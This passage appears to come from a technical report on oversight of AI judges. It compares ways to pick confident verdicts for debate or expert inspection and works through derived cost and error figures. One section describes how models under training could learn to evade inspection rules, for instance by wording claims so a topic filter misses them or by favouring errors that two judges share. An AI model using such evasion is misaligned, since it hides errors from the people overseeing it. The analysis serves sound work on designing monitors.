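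Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where the predicted votes were mostly close to an even split. An operator could hold a debate whenever the method's answer differs from the judge's. However, every question would need a panel, and a human panel could easily take more time than a debate. The method is therefore better suited to questions that recur, or to finding topics for mandatory inspection.

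The "surprisingly popular" method fails if nobody on the panel has the relevant knowledge or if the available evidence is misleading. It also did poorly with people who knew little about the subject. In Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, students predicted the winners of 216 American football games. The method was right on 51.4% of games, compared with 53.9% for a majority vote. Among students who scored in the top fifth on a football quiz, it did slightly better than the vote, at 60.2% against 59.0%. Asking people whether they were experts worked less well than testing them. In a study of US elections, the method was right on 71.8% of races among self-described experts, compared with 77.3% for a majority vote. Future events are a hard test, however, because nobody can know the answer in advance.

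Panels of AI models seem to gain little from the method. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the method gives the right answer no greater expected advantage than a majority vote does. It suggests that language models have less of the systematic bias that the method corrects in people. The paper's version of the method also calculates predictions from how often models agree across a whole set of questions. A person can predict that most people will get the Philadelphia question wrong, but these averages contain no information about any single question.

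### Searching for confident errors

Random checks are a slow way to find rare errors. If one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech and a classifier misses 5% of those pages, an auditor has to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) used this example to argue for paying people to look for errors instead. They offered up to 50 cents for each page that a classifier got wrong, and paid more when the classifier had been more confident.

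A hate-speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages people submitted, compared with 9% of a sample drawn equally from each level of confidence. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors people found were on pages that the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence. The same approach could work for a human judge, with people rewarded for finding questions that the judge answers confidently but wrongly.

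Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search. Their algorithm first divides a classifier's confident predictions into groups and then learns which groups contain errors:

1. It lists short descriptions that fit some of the predictions, such as the presence of a certain word or image feature.
2. It picks a set of descriptions that covers every prediction, favouring groups whose members have similar features and similar confidence.
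3. Someone who knows the right answers checks one random item from each group.
4. The algorithm then repeatedly picks the group with the highest score and requests a check of another random item from it, until the budget runs out.

The score for group *i* is

*u*ᵢ + √(2 log *n* / *n*ᵢ),

where *u*ᵢ is the average payoff from checks in that group (errors found, less a charge for the cost of checking), *n*ᵢ is the number of checks there and *n* is the total. The second term is large for groups with few checks, so the algorithm keeps exploring them. Older checks count for less as a group runs out of unchecked items.

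Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on a classifier that mistook light dogs for cats, like the one described earlier. The search concentrated on white chihuahuas and brown dogs and mostly skipped white cats. When it could check 20% of the confident predictions, it outperformed both random checks and checks of the least confident predictions. In the workload, 123 checks could find up to 55 errors if the search quickly isolated the misconception questions, compared with 21 for random checks (derived).

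The method assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. If misconception questions have nothing in common except that people get them wrong, the search has no feature it can use to find them.

The search also needs a checker who knows the answers, and a debate can't replace that checker. If every verdict that a debate changed were counted as an error, the estimated error rate would be 30% on the misconception questions and 15% on the ordinary ones. The true rates are 84% and 10% (derived). A checker who shares the misconception would make these estimates even less accurate.

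### One critique on every question

A single short critique may take so little compute that it can be used on every question. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this kind of critique on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong AI model wrote and defended an answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the debate condition, a copy of the strong model also acted as critic. The critic could agree with the answer, unlike a debater who has to argue an assigned side.

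The judges' score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised the score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three pairings of models. It made no significant difference in the other two (+1.4 and −0.2 points). One of the 14-point gains shrank to 7.3 with a simpler prompt for the judge.

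In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's first message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, so later speeches added almost nothing. With the critic's help, the judges approved fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as they did without it.

The successful pairings differed from the others in two ways. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked what the critic said. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes an example of each outcome:

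- One program had to build a tree with *n* nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. It rejected only totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The critic pointed this out, and the judge tried *n* = 3 with a total of 3. The minimum there is 5, so the judge changed its verdict and rejected the program.
- Another program failed when *n* was 0, and the critic correctly said so. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence, because it believed the program had a special rule for that case. No such rule existed.

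The second judge came from a pairing in which critics seemed to discourage checking. That judge model's correct verdicts showed independent checking 82% of the time under consultancy but 31% of the time in debates. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the study can't show whether one alone would be enough. The results also don't show how often a critique corrects judges who were initially sure. An operator should therefore test the critic separately on confident verdicts, where its advantage may disappear if it shares the judge's misconceptions.

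A human judge reading 240 words a minute would need about 6.4 hours to read a 150-word critique on each of the 616 skipped questions, plus time to check the claims. Full debates on all of them, at 11 minutes each, would take about 113 hours (derived).

### How the remedies compare

The next table applies the rules to the 616 skipped questions. As in the earlier comparison of auditors, the second judges are right 80% of the time on ordinary questions. On misconception questions, those with similar beliefs are right 30% of the time and those with different beliefs 80%. Inspection corrects a third of the wrong verdicts it covers and overturns 13.1% of the right ones, the rates for the most confident COVID-19 judges. All figures are derived, and some don't add up exactly because of rounding.

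| Rule | Questions inspected | Errors among them (misconception errors) | Corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% minimum chance | 31 | 5 (2) | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| 20% minimum chance | 123 | 21 (10) | 7 | 13 | −7 |
| Misconception class, perfectly recognised | 58 | 49 (49) | 16 | 1 | +15 |
| Misconception class, half recognised | 57 | 27 (25) | 9 | 4 | +5 |
| Disagreement with a similar judge | 165 | 58 (15) | 19 | 14 | +5 |
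| Disagreement with a judge of different beliefs | 185 | 82 (39) | 27 | 13 | +14 |
| Critique on everything | 616 | 103 (49) | 34 | 67 | −33 |

Random selection inspects a typical mix of questions, in which 17% of verdicts are wrong. That is below the 28% break-even point, so inspecting more questions reduces the number of right verdicts. If the expert corrected every error and overturned no right verdicts, each error inspected would add one right verdict, and a 20% inspection minimum would add 21.

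The class rule and the rule based on disagreement with a judge of different beliefs give almost the same net gain, but the disagreement rule would take longer. Debating the perfectly recognised class would take about 11 hours. The disagreement rule would need about 34 hours of debate and another 25 hours for a human judge to give second verdicts at the fact-checkers' pace (derived). However, it doesn't require the operator to know in advance which questions are misleading.

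The last row is probably too pessimistic, because its harm rate comes from debates in which someone had to argue against every right answer. A good critic would usually agree with a right answer. Critiquing everything would at least break even if it overturned fewer than 6.7% of right verdicts (derived). The judges in the three successful pairings rejected about as many right answers with a critic as without one, which suggests that AI judges can keep the rate that low.

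The table leaves out the surprisingly popular method because the workload doesn't specify what people predict about each other.

### When judges or models learn the rule

People adapt to rules that affect their time or pay. Judges may overstate their confidence to avoid an 11-minute debate, and if they know that questions about capitals always go to debate, they may give careless first verdicts on them. The searchers in the study by Attenberg and colleagues exploited early versions of the payment rule. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong, while others looked for harmless pages it had flagged, because those were easier to find. The researchers had to split the task in two and pay separately for each kind of error.

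The surprisingly popular method can also be manipulated. Someone who wants an answer to win can predict that few people will choose it, which makes its actual support look surprising. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues recommend paying people partly for accurate predictions.

If answers that avoid inspection earn more reward, training can favour them even if the operator keeps the inspection rule secret from the model. For example, a model might learn to word a claim so that a topic filter misses it. If disagreement between two judges triggers a debate, training favours errors that both judges accept, so the second judge may expose fewer errors over time than it did in testing.

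A minimum rate of random inspection is harder to evade because selection doesn't depend on anything in the answer, but a model can still learn to win the debates that follow. The operator should keep some random inspections alongside any targeted rule, because a drop in the errors found under that rule could mean that the errors have stopped or that they have moved to answers the rule doesn't cover.

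### Updating the classes and the threshold

Audit findings can suggest new classes of cases for mandatory inspection. Before adopting a class, the operator should check a fresh random sample from it. The errors that suggested the class can't show how common such errors are in it, because the operator defined the class to include them.

In the earlier audit example, 12 of 41 health sentences (29%) had wrong verdicts. If debate worked there as it did for the COVID-19 judges, that rate would be just above the break-even point. But the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 46% (derived), so the operator should check more sentences before sending every health claim to debate. If the auditor finds that all 12 errors come from one mistaken belief about a drug, it would be better to send a narrower class of claims to debate, or to give the judges a note with the correct information.

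Mandatory debate can also stop being useful for a class of questions. Once judges have learned that many capitals are not the largest city, their error rate on such questions may fall below the break-even point, and mandatory debates would start doing more harm than good. The operator can detect this by having an auditor check a sample of first verdicts within the class.

Whether to raise the threshold depends on the error rate among the questions that the change would newly send to debate. One judge described earlier answered 500 of the skipped questions with 90% confidence and got 20 of them wrong. Raising the threshold to 95% would send all 500 to debate. At the rates used here, debate would correct about 7 errors and overturn about 63 right verdicts (derived), so the escape share would fall but the judge would become less accurate. The same judge was wrong on 30 of 300 questions answered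 with 99% confidence. Those errors are more concentrated, but raising the threshold enough to reach them would send almost everything to debate, so the operator should look for a class that contains them.

Raising the threshold makes sense if audits find that more than 28% of verdicts just above it are wrong and the errors are spread across many topics. If the errors come mostly from one topic, a mandatory class for that topic can catch them without sending the judge's other confident verdicts to debate.
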